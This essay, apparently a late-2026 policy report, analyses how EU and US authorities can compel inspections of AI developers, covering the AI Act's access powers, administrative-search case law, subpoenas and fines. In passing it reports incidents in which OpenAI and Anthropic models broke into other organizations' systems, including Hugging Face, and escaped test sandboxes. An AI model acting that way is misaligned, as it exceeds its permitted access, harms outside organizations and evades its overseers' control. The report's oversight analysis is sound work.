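A simple rule is to inspect when *q* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *q* is the chance that the suspicion is right, *H* is the harm an inspection would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of the inspection to both sides. If a $2 million inspection could prevent a $500 million disaster, the chance that the suspicion is right would only have to be above 0.4 percent. If the same inspection could prevent only $4 million of harm, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. A single probability threshold for every case would therefore be too high for the gravest dangers or too low for minor violations such as late paperwork.

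The formula can also justify almost any inspection if officials imagine a large enough disaster. Developers would then face constant visits. Rivals could file complaints to slow a competitor down, and a government could use inspections against a company it disliked.

Suppose an authority receives 100 tips a year and five of them point to serious problems. A loose filter might pass four of the five, along with 10 of the 95 false ones. Inspectors would make 14 visits, and 10 would find nothing serious. A strict filter might pass two of the serious tips and one false tip. Two of the three visits would find serious problems, but the authority would miss the other three problems. A high success rate can therefore be a sign that officials are too cautious about ordering inspections.

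In 2001, after finding cracks at one nuclear plant, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked other reactor operators about similar damage. Its staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let the plant run until mid-February 2002. In March, workers found that acid had eaten a large cavity through the steel head of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the agency's decision.

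The threshold can be lower for measures that burden the company less. An order to keep logs for 60 days does little harm if the tip is false, so one credible report should be enough. A request for specific records might require some support from a second source, unless the danger is grave. An unannounced visit should require evidence of a serious breach or danger, or a real risk that the company will destroy records. By that standard, the June 27 alert at OpenAI would have justified preserving the logs and asking questions the same day, and the July 5 takeover would have justified a visit.

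To limit harassment of developers, the law could require officials to record the trigger and scope of each inspection and get approval from someone who didn't receive the tip. The developer could challenge the decision after the inspection, but couldn't delay it. The authority could also publish how many for-cause inspections each company had received and how many found a serious problem. If a developer had nine inspections in a year that found no serious problem, while its competitors had one each, it could take these figures to a court or a legislature.

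## How the European Union can demand access

The European Commission has several of the powers that American officials lack. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order corrections and impose fines. It exercises these powers through its AI Office. The AI Act applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco.

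Before that date the Commission could ask for access but had no power under the Act to require it. In spring 2026, European officials had difficulty getting access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

### From a conversation to a fine

The European Commission's online edition of the Act has the official texts of *Article 90* (expert alerts), *Article 91* (requests for information), *Article 92* (evaluations) and *Article 93* (corrective measures). In the Act, "systemic risk" means the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

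| Step | What starts it | What the developer must do | Fine for refusing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | The AI Office proposes talks before making a formal demand | Nothing | No |
| Request for information | The Commission needs the material to assess compliance, or its scientific panel asks for it with good reasons | Supply documents and answers by the deadline | Yes |
| Model evaluation | The answers were insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | Give the access that the Commission specifies | Yes |
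| Expert alert | The scientific panel suspects a concrete risk, or thinks a model belongs in the systemic-risk category | Nothing until the Commission acts on the alert | No |
| Corrective measures | The Commission considers them necessary and appropriate | Carry them out | Yes |

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

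Suppose the Commission doubts that a developer tested a released model properly. It can ask for the documents that the Act already requires the developer to keep, such as test results and risk assessments, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, but the Act doesn't fix the deadline's length. The developer's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible if they leave something out.

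Article 91 gives officials no right to question the engineer who ran the tests. They get the company's answer, which several people will have edited, and they can't compare the engineer's recollection with the manager's.

If a developer's answers to a request for information are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the Board, a body of representatives from the member states. If the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can skip the request, which could save weeks.

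The Act's closest equivalent to a trigger for a for-cause inspection is an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons for suspicion. The Commission may then use any of its powers over models, but it doesn't have to. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also lodge complaints, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. They may notice a problem before the panel does because they use the model every day.

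Article 93, on corrective measures, lets the Commission tell a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. Oddly, it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. To make a developer reduce such a risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting or recalling a model has no such condition, so if it is read literally, the Commission could take a model off the market more easily than it could order a better safeguard. A court would probably want strong evidence for such a drastic step. The developer may also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

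The EU's fines are far larger than California's. For a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be €300 million. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, that would deter violations that save the developer up to €30 million, compared with $100,000 in California.

But the Act has no daily penalty for a developer that keeps refusing access to a model. The Commission can consider how long the refusal lasted when it sets the fine, but a developer that has already decided to pay has little reason to grant access sooner.

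### What the Commission can ask to see

Article 92 mentions access through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to reach a model, and through other technical means, "including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the powers began.

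When the Commission demands access, its decision must specify the tools, the parts of the model and the time limit. The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. This can amount to what outside testers call white-box access.

Under the regulation, the Commission's access may also include every level of access that the developer gives its employees. If a researcher at the company can run a helpful-only version of the model or read its raw reasoning, the Commission can ask to do the same. This rule should stay useful longer than a list of techniques would, because the Commission's access can grow as the company gives its researchers new tools. The regulation also allows the Commission to ask for more access than employees have, so a developer couldn't keep officials away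 from a component by locking out its own staff.

The main limit is that the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. A developer could reasonably object if officials wanted the weights merely to check whether a public chatbot refuses certain questions. The regulation doesn't settle whether "access to model weights" means taking a copy of them or working with them on the developer's servers. The Commission would have to decide each time, and leaving them on the servers is much safer.

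The Commission can set minimum connection speeds, and the developer must remove any constraint that would materially impede the evaluation. Otherwise, a developer could technically comply while making the tests useless, for instance by giving officials a very slow connection. Running 100,000 test questions would take about a week at ten queries a minute, but under two hours at 1,000 a minute.

The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging of how officials use the model. This stops the developer from learning what officials suspect or training its next model on their test questions.

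Switching off the logs creates a security risk, though. If someone stole an official's password, the developer would have no record of what they did with it. This can happen even to careful people, as it did when METR's key was stolen. The developer would also find it harder to challenge a result if it couldn't see how the Commission got it. The regulation lets the Commission order the logs switched off only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, but it doesn't require the Commission to keep its own log. An encrypted log that neither side could open alone would solve most of these problems.

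### Outside experts

The AI Office will often need help with tests this technical. The regulation lets the Commission appoint independent experts through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. Before choosing an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management or staff with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with the developer or its competitors during at least the previous 12 months. It must also check the expert's security arrangements.

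The Commission can weigh these factors, but none of them automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban on experts with recent developer contracts would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, because they learned by working with the developers. But an expert who hopes for more work from a developer has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat did, although here the Commission chooses the expert, not the developer.

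The developer can object to an expert in writing but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. It may also do so if the expert's independence is in serious doubt or the expert fails to protect confidential information.

### Deadlines and emergency orders

The Commission can use all these powers before it formally opens proceedings. Opening proceedings is a step toward a possible fine. If the Commission concludes that the company probably broke the law, it sends the company preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond, about the same as the 15 business days that drug makers have to answer the FDA's inspectors. The response can't exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes with evidence. The company can ask for more time, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives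 late.

The company can't see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings. Even then, only its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the unredacted documents, which may include a competitor's secrets.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from the day it ended. Suppose a developer carries out an inadequate risk assessment on March 1, 2027, and corrects it the same day. The Commission would normally have until March 1, 2032. A request for information, a demand for model access or even an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years. Restarts cannot extend the deadline beyond ten years, so the Commission would have until March 1, 2037, at the latest, unless a court challenge had suspended the period. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and steps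 to enforce payment restart that period too.

Five years is long enough for a slow investigation, but the evidence may be gone sooner, because the regulation doesn't require developers to keep their logs for that long.

In urgent cases, the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. There must also be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.

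The legal basis for these orders may be weak. The Commission adopted the regulation under two clauses of the Act that let it write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither clause mentions emergency orders, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that legislators had not granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only lets it do so sooner. That reply is strongest for an order to keep a model off the market. It is much weaker for an order to stop a training run, because the Act does not list this among the Commission's powers over models.

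### Can officials enter the building?

The Commission has no power to enter a developer's premises to investigate a general-purpose model. Articles 91 and 92 cover information and technical access to the model, and neither mentions offices or data centers. The implementing regulation includes access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, but this most naturally means a connection to the servers. An implementing regulation also shouldn't be able to create a right of entry that the Act leaves out.

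Officials in the EU can inspect companies' premises under several related areas of law. Under competition law, Commission inspectors can arrive at a company unannounced, copy its files and seal its rooms. They can also search an executive's home if a court agrees. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives the Commission similar powers over the business premises of the largest platforms and search engines, and lets it demand explanations of their algorithms. Market surveillance law lets national officials make unannounced visits to companies that sell products such as toys and machinery.

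The AI Act's rules changed in July 2026, but only for AI systems. A model is a set of trained weights, such as GPT-6, while a system is a product built around a model, such as ChatGPT. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model. It set out the office's inspection powers in a new Article 75a. The original Act had already given the office market surveillance powers over systems that shared a developer with their model, and the amendment clarified and extended those powers. The amendment left Articles 90 to 93 and 101 unchanged.

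| EU law | Can officials enter? | Can they question staff during the visit? | Daily penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose models | No | No | None |
| AI Act: systems under the AI Office | Yes, business premises in the EU | Yes | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, for the largest platforms and search engines | Yes | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
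| Competition law | Yes, and homes with a court's permission | Yes | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Market surveillance law | Yes, through national authorities | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* reproduces the new inspection rules for AI systems. Officials may examine and copy data on any medium, ask staff for explanations and record the answers, and seal premises during the inspection. They can do this even before opening an investigation. If the company resists, the national authority must help, using the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the planned measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but can't question the need for the inspection or demand the AI Office's file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

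The daily penalty shows how much stronger these powers are than the ones over models. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, 5 percent of average daily turnover is about €1.4 million. After 219 days of refusal, the penalties could exceed the maximum one-off fine for refusing access to a model. The AI Office can also order a company to preserve data about a system, a power the Act does not give it for models.

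Officials must tell a developer the subject and purpose of an inspection, which limits their ability to examine the model during a visit to inspect its chatbot. For example, a visit about the chatbot's labeling of AI-generated images wouldn't justify a search for records of a hacking test. The amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, so for now visits would mostly concern banned practices and transparency.

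Officials can test the model remotely, so the missing right of entry matters more for checking what people at the company do. A remote connection won't reveal an unregistered test machine under someone's desk, and officials have to rely on the company to find all the relevant documents. A right to enter premises in the EU would only partly fix this, because OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their research in the United States.

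### The first requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month. On August 29, the AI Office sent two sets of formal requests, according to Mondaq. The first concerned safety and security, including independent evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office.

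This looks like a routine audit by mail. The safety questions covered ongoing practices rather than a single suspected breach, although the Commission may have had private reasons for choosing particular companies. The data requests had a clearer trigger, since anyone could see that the summaries were missing. These requests also show why a company might accept an invitation to talk even though it can decline.

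In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. Bloomberg reports that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and any effects on organizations in the EU. *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, from the French technology site KultureGeek, adds that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since then, and that it received their replies on November 24.

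By then, four months had passed since OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Part of the delay was unavoidable because the Commission's powers began only in August, but the Commission still waited until October to ask. The evidence from July survives only to the extent that the companies chose to preserve it or other authorities required them to.

Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was still the position on December 6. Proceedings could cause trouble with Washington, because President Trump has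 accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

Opening proceedings would show that the Commission was considering a fine and would restart the five-year limitation period, but it would not give the Commission any new investigative powers.

The companies could also argue that the Commission can't fine them for conduct that predates its power to impose fines. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but its provision on fines took effect only on August 2, 2026, after the attacks. The Commission's safest response would be to focus on failures that continued after that date, such as a risk assessment that still ignored the possibility of a model escaping from its test environment.

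### Models still under test

The AI Act may not cover these incidents at all. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

Under the reading most favorable to the companies, an unreleased model in a test environment is not a general-purpose model under the Act, and its developer has no duties to the Commission concerning it. According to Stanciuc, legal experts raised this objection in October because the incidents happened during testing. The exemption makes sense because researchers try out many models that nobody will sell.

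The people who spoke to Bloomberg made the opposing argument that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. KultureGeek points to Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of both developing and selling them. Article 53 also requires records of how a developer trained and tested its model. Developers have to do some of this work before release, so the exemption can hardly cover everything that happens in the laboratory.

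The Commission could also argue that Article 2 doesn't exempt tests in real-world conditions, and that Hugging Face's servers count as such conditions. This argument seems weaker. The Act defines such a test as one that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory to collect data about a system's intended use, whereas a model that escapes from a sandbox has left the test its developer planned.

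Internal use of a model may be easier to bring under the Act than testing. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and then sells that system or puts it into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that used such a model to run part of its European business could therefore come under the Act before any customer used the model. It would still be hard to describe a sandbox test in California as putting a system into service in Europe.

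The result may depend on whether and when the developer released the model. If a model was already on the EU market when it attacked someone during a test, the exemption for work before release wouldn't apply. If the developer released it later, the Commission could reasonably ask whether the developer had assessed the risks during development and learned from the attack. An internal research model that never reaches customers is the hardest case. Anthropic's incidents involved both named Claude models and an internal research model, so the Commission may need to establish when, if ever, each one reached the EU market.

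The Commission's case for access seems strongest when it investigates how a company prepared a model that it later sold, and is much weaker when officials want to supervise a test as it happens. The Commission can request any information necessary to assess the company's compliance, which could include an old test of an unreleased model. But Article 92 only allows it to evaluate general-purpose models, and an unreleased model may not meet that definition, so the Commission might not be entitled to test a dangerous prototype itself.

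If the courts accept the companies' broader reading, a developer could remove an incident from the Act's scope by scrapping the model involved, even if the same staff used the same faulty test environment for the next model. If a developer kept a model off the European market, the Commission would have no right to test it under the Act, even if customers elsewhere could use it to attack European companies.

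## Compelling access in the United States

An American authority would be much closer to the evidence, because OpenAI, Anthropic and several rivals do most of their research in the United States. But the Constitution limits what officials can do when a company refuses to let them in. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and allows a judge to issue a warrant only on probable cause. In a criminal case, that means specific evidence that officers will find signs of a crime. An official on a routine inspection has no such evidence, because the visit is meant to find out whether anything is wrong.

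### From a San Francisco apartment to a Los Angeles motel

The Supreme Court set the basic rule in two decisions on the same day in June 1967. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine yearly visit learned that Roland Camara was living in ground-floor premises that had no permit for residential use. Camara turned inspectors away three times because they had no warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Court held that he had a right to insist on a warrant. But the city could get one without suspecting his home in particular, as long as it followed reasonable standards for choosing where to inspect, based on factors such as the type of building or the time since the last visit.

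*See v. City of Seattle* extended this rule to business premises that aren't open to the public, after Norman See refused to unlock a warehouse for a fire inspector.

The exceptions began with a liquor case, *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970). Federal agents asked a New York caterer to open a locked storeroom. When the caterer's president asked whether they had a warrant, the agents broke the lock and seized bottles. The Court accepted that Congress could allow warrantless inspections of liquor sellers, whom governments had supervised closely for centuries. But Congress had chosen to fine sellers who refused inspection rather than authorize agents to break in, so the search was illegal.

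*United States v. Biswell* (1972) extended warrantless inspections to gun dealers. A New Mexico pawnshop owner with a federal license to sell sporting weapons asked an agent for a warrant. The agent showed him the statute that allowed the search, and the owner opened the storeroom, where the agent found two sawed-off rifles. The Court upheld the search, reasoning that dealers know about the inspections when they take the license and that inspectors need surprise because guns are so easy to hide.

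In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the government argued for similar treatment of almost every employer. A federal workplace inspector had visited an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho because the agency's selection process picked it, and nobody had complained about it. The Court required a warrant but again made it easy to get. The agency could rely on a general inspection plan drawn from neutral sources, such as the number of workers in each industry, and could apply without telling the company first.

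*Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) concerned a Wisconsin stone quarry whose president refused a follow-up inspection. Federal law required at least two inspections a year of every surface mine and four of every underground one, and set out in detailed standards what inspectors would check. The Court allowed these inspections without a warrant, partly because inspectors couldn't force their way in. If an owner refused, they had to ask a court for an order, and the owner could object there. The Court also rejected the idea that warrantless inspections should be limited to industries with a long history of inspection, because that would exclude new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power.

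*New York v. Burger* (1987) turned these decisions into a test. Police officers had searched a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law on vehicle dismantlers and found stolen cars. The Court held that inspectors may search a "closely regulated" business without a warrant if they meet three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Warrantless inspections are necessary to further that scheme.
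3. The law is certain and regular enough to replace a warrant. It must tell the owner that inspections will happen and what they cover, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

The most recent of these cases, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), struck down a city law that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, and had no chance to have a neutral party review the demand first. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* explains that the Court declined to call hotels closely regulated because that would turn a narrow exception into the rule. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, an officer who reasonably suspects that the owner will alter the register may still seize it until the review is over.

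### Are AI developers closely regulated?

If AI developers count as a closely regulated industry, a statute could let inspectors arrive at their offices with no warrant and no warning. The Supreme Court has recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Lower courts have accepted more. In November 2025, a federal appeals court upheld Maine's rule that certain lobster boats carry satellite trackers that run whenever the boat is in the water (Casemine, *Thompson v. Wilson*). That ruling could support a law requiring developers to keep continuous records of their computing use. The Institute for Justice, which opposes warrantless inspections, objects that lower courts have stretched this exception to the warrant requirement far beyond what the Supreme Court intended. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has made a similar complaint to another appeals court.

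A case about a Kansas dog business gives a fairly practical way to decide whether a business is closely regulated. The owner objected to a state law requiring the premises to be ready for inspection within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. The Tenth Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court for Kansas and neighboring states, sent the case back for the lower court to decide that question. The Animal Legal & Historical Center lists the factors the court thought relevant: the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the regulation is, whether other jurisdictions have similar schemes, and the threat the industry could pose.

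The first factor weighs against inspection, because no American official has ever had a right to inspect AI developers without a warrant. Regulation is growing but still limited, and only Illinois has enacted a law requiring audits. Other jurisdictions are beginning to regulate developers, but even the European Commission can't enter their premises to investigate a general-purpose model. Only the last factor clearly favors inspection. The test under *Patel* is whether an industry poses a clear and significant risk to the public, and a company whose agents have broken into another company's servers will have difficulty arguing that it poses no such risk.

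The *Burger* conditions for warrantless inspections raise a more basic difficulty. The government's interest in preventing catastrophes is surely substantial. Whether inspections need to be warrantless is debatable. There are few developers and a judge can approve a warrant within hours, but an engineer can disconnect a machine in minutes. The third condition requires a law that sets out when inspectors may come and what they may examine. It can't be met today because no American law gives inspectors that authority over AI developers.

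So AI developers probably don't count as closely regulated in December 2026. Congress could change that, and the Court's remark about nuclear power suggests that it could do so even though the industry is new. A careful statute would name the companies it covers, set a minimum frequency for visits, list the systems inspectors could examine and limit visits to certain hours. Even then, I would expect a court to be cautious about access to private messages, which have much less to do with safety equipment than a quarry's machinery does.

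### A warrant from a neutral plan

A legislature could avoid most of this uncertainty by giving an agency authority to inspect and requiring a warrant when a developer refuses. Suppose six developers have 300 covered systems between them. The agency might publish a plan to inspect 12 of them each month, chosen by lottery, and to revisit any system where it found a serious fault within the past year. To get a warrant, an official would show a judge the plan and the result of the draw, and would not need a reason to suspect the company.

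An official with a specific tip could apply on that basis instead. The evidence could be weaker than in a criminal case, but it would have to concern the place the official wanted to search. In either case, the agency could apply without telling the developer, so it could still arrive unannounced.

Courts check whether officials use the easier standard for its proper purpose. In May 2025 a federal judge in Texas refused to issue an administrative warrant for an immigration raid on a workplace. According to Inside Privacy, the judge held that such a raid needed the stronger evidence required for a criminal search. An AI inspector who was really collecting evidence for a prosecution could face the same objection.

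The application should also ask the judge to order the company to stop deleting the relevant logs and to give the inspector working accounts, since an inspector without a login would learn very little.

### Subpoenas and attorneys general

Officials can get documents with much less justification. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission wanted reports from salt producers to see whether they were obeying an earlier order. The Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate because it suspects a violation or simply because it wants assurance that there isn't one. A court will generally enforce the demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is specific enough and the information is reasonably relevant.

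A court would probably uphold a demand for the logs of every hacking test run on three named servers in June, but not a demand for every message about safety since 2020. Scale can also be a problem when the government asks many companies for everything they have. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have made home-sharing platforms hand over data on nearly all their hosts every month. Hans (2018), in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, had already questioned such transfers from technology companies to regulators because much of the data concerns individuals.

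Subpoenas are slow to enforce because a company can usually refuse to comply without penalty until the agency gets a court order, and risks contempt only after that. The company can't safely use the delay to destroy records, because doing so to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

State attorneys general can use subpoenas too. California law lets its attorney general demand documents and answers before filing a lawsuit, and the state's courts apply a standard much like the one in *Morton Salt*. California used this power to subpoena OpenAI in September 2026. The state's lawsuit in November gave it another way to obtain evidence, because each side in a civil case can demand evidence from the other. California's rules allow the state to question witnesses under oath and to inspect, test or sample property and electronic records relevant to its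 claims.

A lawsuit can therefore compel broader access to a developer than any AI statute now in force. But lawsuits are a slow way to find out what happened, and OpenAI can contest each request. The FRONTIER Act would give state attorneys general a more direct role by letting them sue over denied access, but a federal suit over the same violation would pause theirs.

### The Defense Production Act

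The Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president steer private industry for national defense, already contains an inspection power that sounds broad enough for AI. Under section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code), the president may require reports, inspect a company's records, premises or property, and take sworn testimony. If a company ignores a subpoena, a court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. A person who willfully refuses can also face a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both.

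Before an inspection, someone with proper authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. A company can keep its original records on site if it supplies certified copies. More importantly, the inspection must help enforce or administer the Act. The Act expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense, so officials could probably ask how much computing power a developer has. Checking whether the developer followed its own safety framework is much further from the Act's purpose.

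President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require AI developers to report on training, safety tests and the protection of model weights, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. The government has since rescinded the order. Critics in Congress feared that the reports would turn into a permission system, but a Commerce Department adviser told a House committee in December 2023 that the department saw them as a way to gather information, not as an approval process (Axios, 2023). The Mercatus Center, a research group that favors lighter regulation, argues that even requiring these reports stretched the Act beyond its text and history. Lawfare considers the Act an unlikely basis for making developers submit their models for vetting.

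The Act may also be about to lapse. It was due to expire on September 30, 2026. A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would move the date to December 11, and the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) announces a stopgap law, signed on September 2, that extended a broad range of programs. Section 705 is supposed to last for two years after the Act ends, but it is itself among the provisions that expire, so a reluctant company could argue that it had lapsed too. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would extend the Act to 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August.

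### Access in exchange for a license or a contract

The government can also make consent to inspections a condition of permission to operate. Gun dealers accept inspections when they take a license, and AI developers could accept them under a similar arrangement. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would forbid large developers to build or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. Congress could require that statement to include consent to inspections. The consent would need clear limits, since the Court in *Barlow's* refused to treat a company as having agreed to searches merely because it did business.

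Officials could make access to a model, its test records and the staff who maintain it a condition of a government contract. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) counts conditions on federal funding among the more promising existing powers. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay whose author was about to join OpenAI, suggests that the government buy models only from companies that private auditors have certified. The author expects insurers and large corporate customers to want the certificate too, so losing it could cost a company far more than the federal contract.

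A contract alone may not give the government much leverage. In 2025 the Pentagon gave several developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. For a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, that is at most 1 percent of one year's revenue. A company with something serious to hide could give up the contract, but not a license that all its models needed.

### Trade secrets and the right to silence

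A developer usually can't refuse an inspection on the grounds that it would expose trade secrets. The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), is about how the government handles trade secrets it already has. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to get its pesticides approved, and the agency later planned to disclose some of the data and use it to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay for taking them.

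The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for material that companies marked as secret, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after a 1978 amendment, because it knew how the EPA might use the data and chose to seek approval anyway.

An inspection law should therefore state in advance who may see a developer's secrets and what will be made public. The FRONTIER Act does some of this by exempting verifiers' reports and supporting materials from public records requests. But a legislature shouldn't assume that giving developers advance notice entitles it to publish anything it wants. In 2002 a federal appeals court stopped Massachusetts from enforcing a law that allowed it to publish each cigarette brand's ingredients. A law that lets inspectors read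 a training method in a secure room is much easier to defend than one that publishes it.

The Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves, but it doesn't give corporations that right. The Supreme Court held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they would incriminate the employee. The privilege therefore doesn't protect an AI developer's logs, but an engineer can still refuse to answer a question if the answer might help convict them of a crime.

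This could matter after an incident, when the people who know most may have the strongest reason to stay silent. Prosecutors can overcome a refusal to testify by granting immunity, which bars them from using the testimony, or anything they learn from it, against the witness. Immunity might make it very difficult to prosecute the witness later. An inspector who mainly wants to prevent another escape might be more willing to accept that than a prosecutor. This trade-off would matter much less if logs were good enough to reconstruct events without a confession.

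### What a refusal costs

Penalties can deter companies from refusing inspections, without any need for forced entry. Refusing a lawful FDA inspection is itself a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison for a first offense. Since 2012, a drug has also counted as "adulterated" if the owner of the factory that makes it delays, denies or limits an inspection. Companies can't lawfully ship adulterated drugs between states, even if nothing is wrong with the drugs themselves. So if the owner blocks an inspection, the FDA doesn't have to prove that the factory has a problem.

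The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on daily fines. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a very large developer that denies access to its licensed verifier owes up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately. The same maximum applies to a large developer that shuts out its yearly compliance auditor. Thirty days of refusal would therefore cost up to

30 × $1 million = $30 million.

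For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $600 million, or 20 times as much. The American fine would take 600 days to reach that amount.

| Consequence for a developer with $20 billion in turnover | Maximum cost of 30 days | Share of yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act fine for one continuing denial of access | $30 million | 0.15% |
| FRONTIER Act fine if a court counts three separate denials | $90 million | 0.45% |
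| FRONTIER Act fine for defying an emergency order | $300 million | 1.5% |
| EU fine for refusing access to a model | $600 million | 3% |
| Losing all sales, as a ban on every product would cause | $1.64 billion | 8.2% |

The table includes the second row because the bill doesn't explain how to count violations. A developer that refused access to its logs, engineers and servers might have committed one violation or three. The EU figure is the maximum for the whole refusal, not a monthly charge, so the comparison would look different after two years.

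Whether $30 million is enough depends on what the developer gains by refusing. A new model that adds $1 billion a year in revenue brings in about $2.7 million a day. If an inspection would probably delay its release, paying $1 million a day to keep inspectors out could be profitable. But a smaller company that averaged $17 million a year in revenue, roughly the bottom of the bill's range, would owe nearly two years' revenue after refusing for a month.

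The US attorney general could also ask a court to order access. This is probably a stronger threat than daily fines, because a developer that still refused would be in contempt of court.

The bill's list of finable violations includes refusing the verifier but omits the clause that gives the Commerce Department and the attorney general access to the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials. A developer could therefore cooperate with a verifier it had chosen and then withhold those materials from the government without incurring a daily fine. Officials would have to seek a court order to get them.

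The daily fine could also conflict with *Patel*. Suppose a developer refuses on March 1 because it honestly believes that the verifier has no right to certain files, and a judge rules against it on March 31. It might then owe $30 million for seeking that ruling. The government would answer that a court decides on the penalty before anyone pays it, and that the verifier is a private firm the developer hired. The second answer is not conclusive, because in 1989 the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches on the grounds that federal rules had encouraged them.

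Congress could deal with this by giving the developer five days to challenge a request in court and starting the fine only if the developer lost. The developer would have to preserve the files in the meantime. A short delay would be reasonable if it meant the fine survived its first legal challenge.

### Stopping the model

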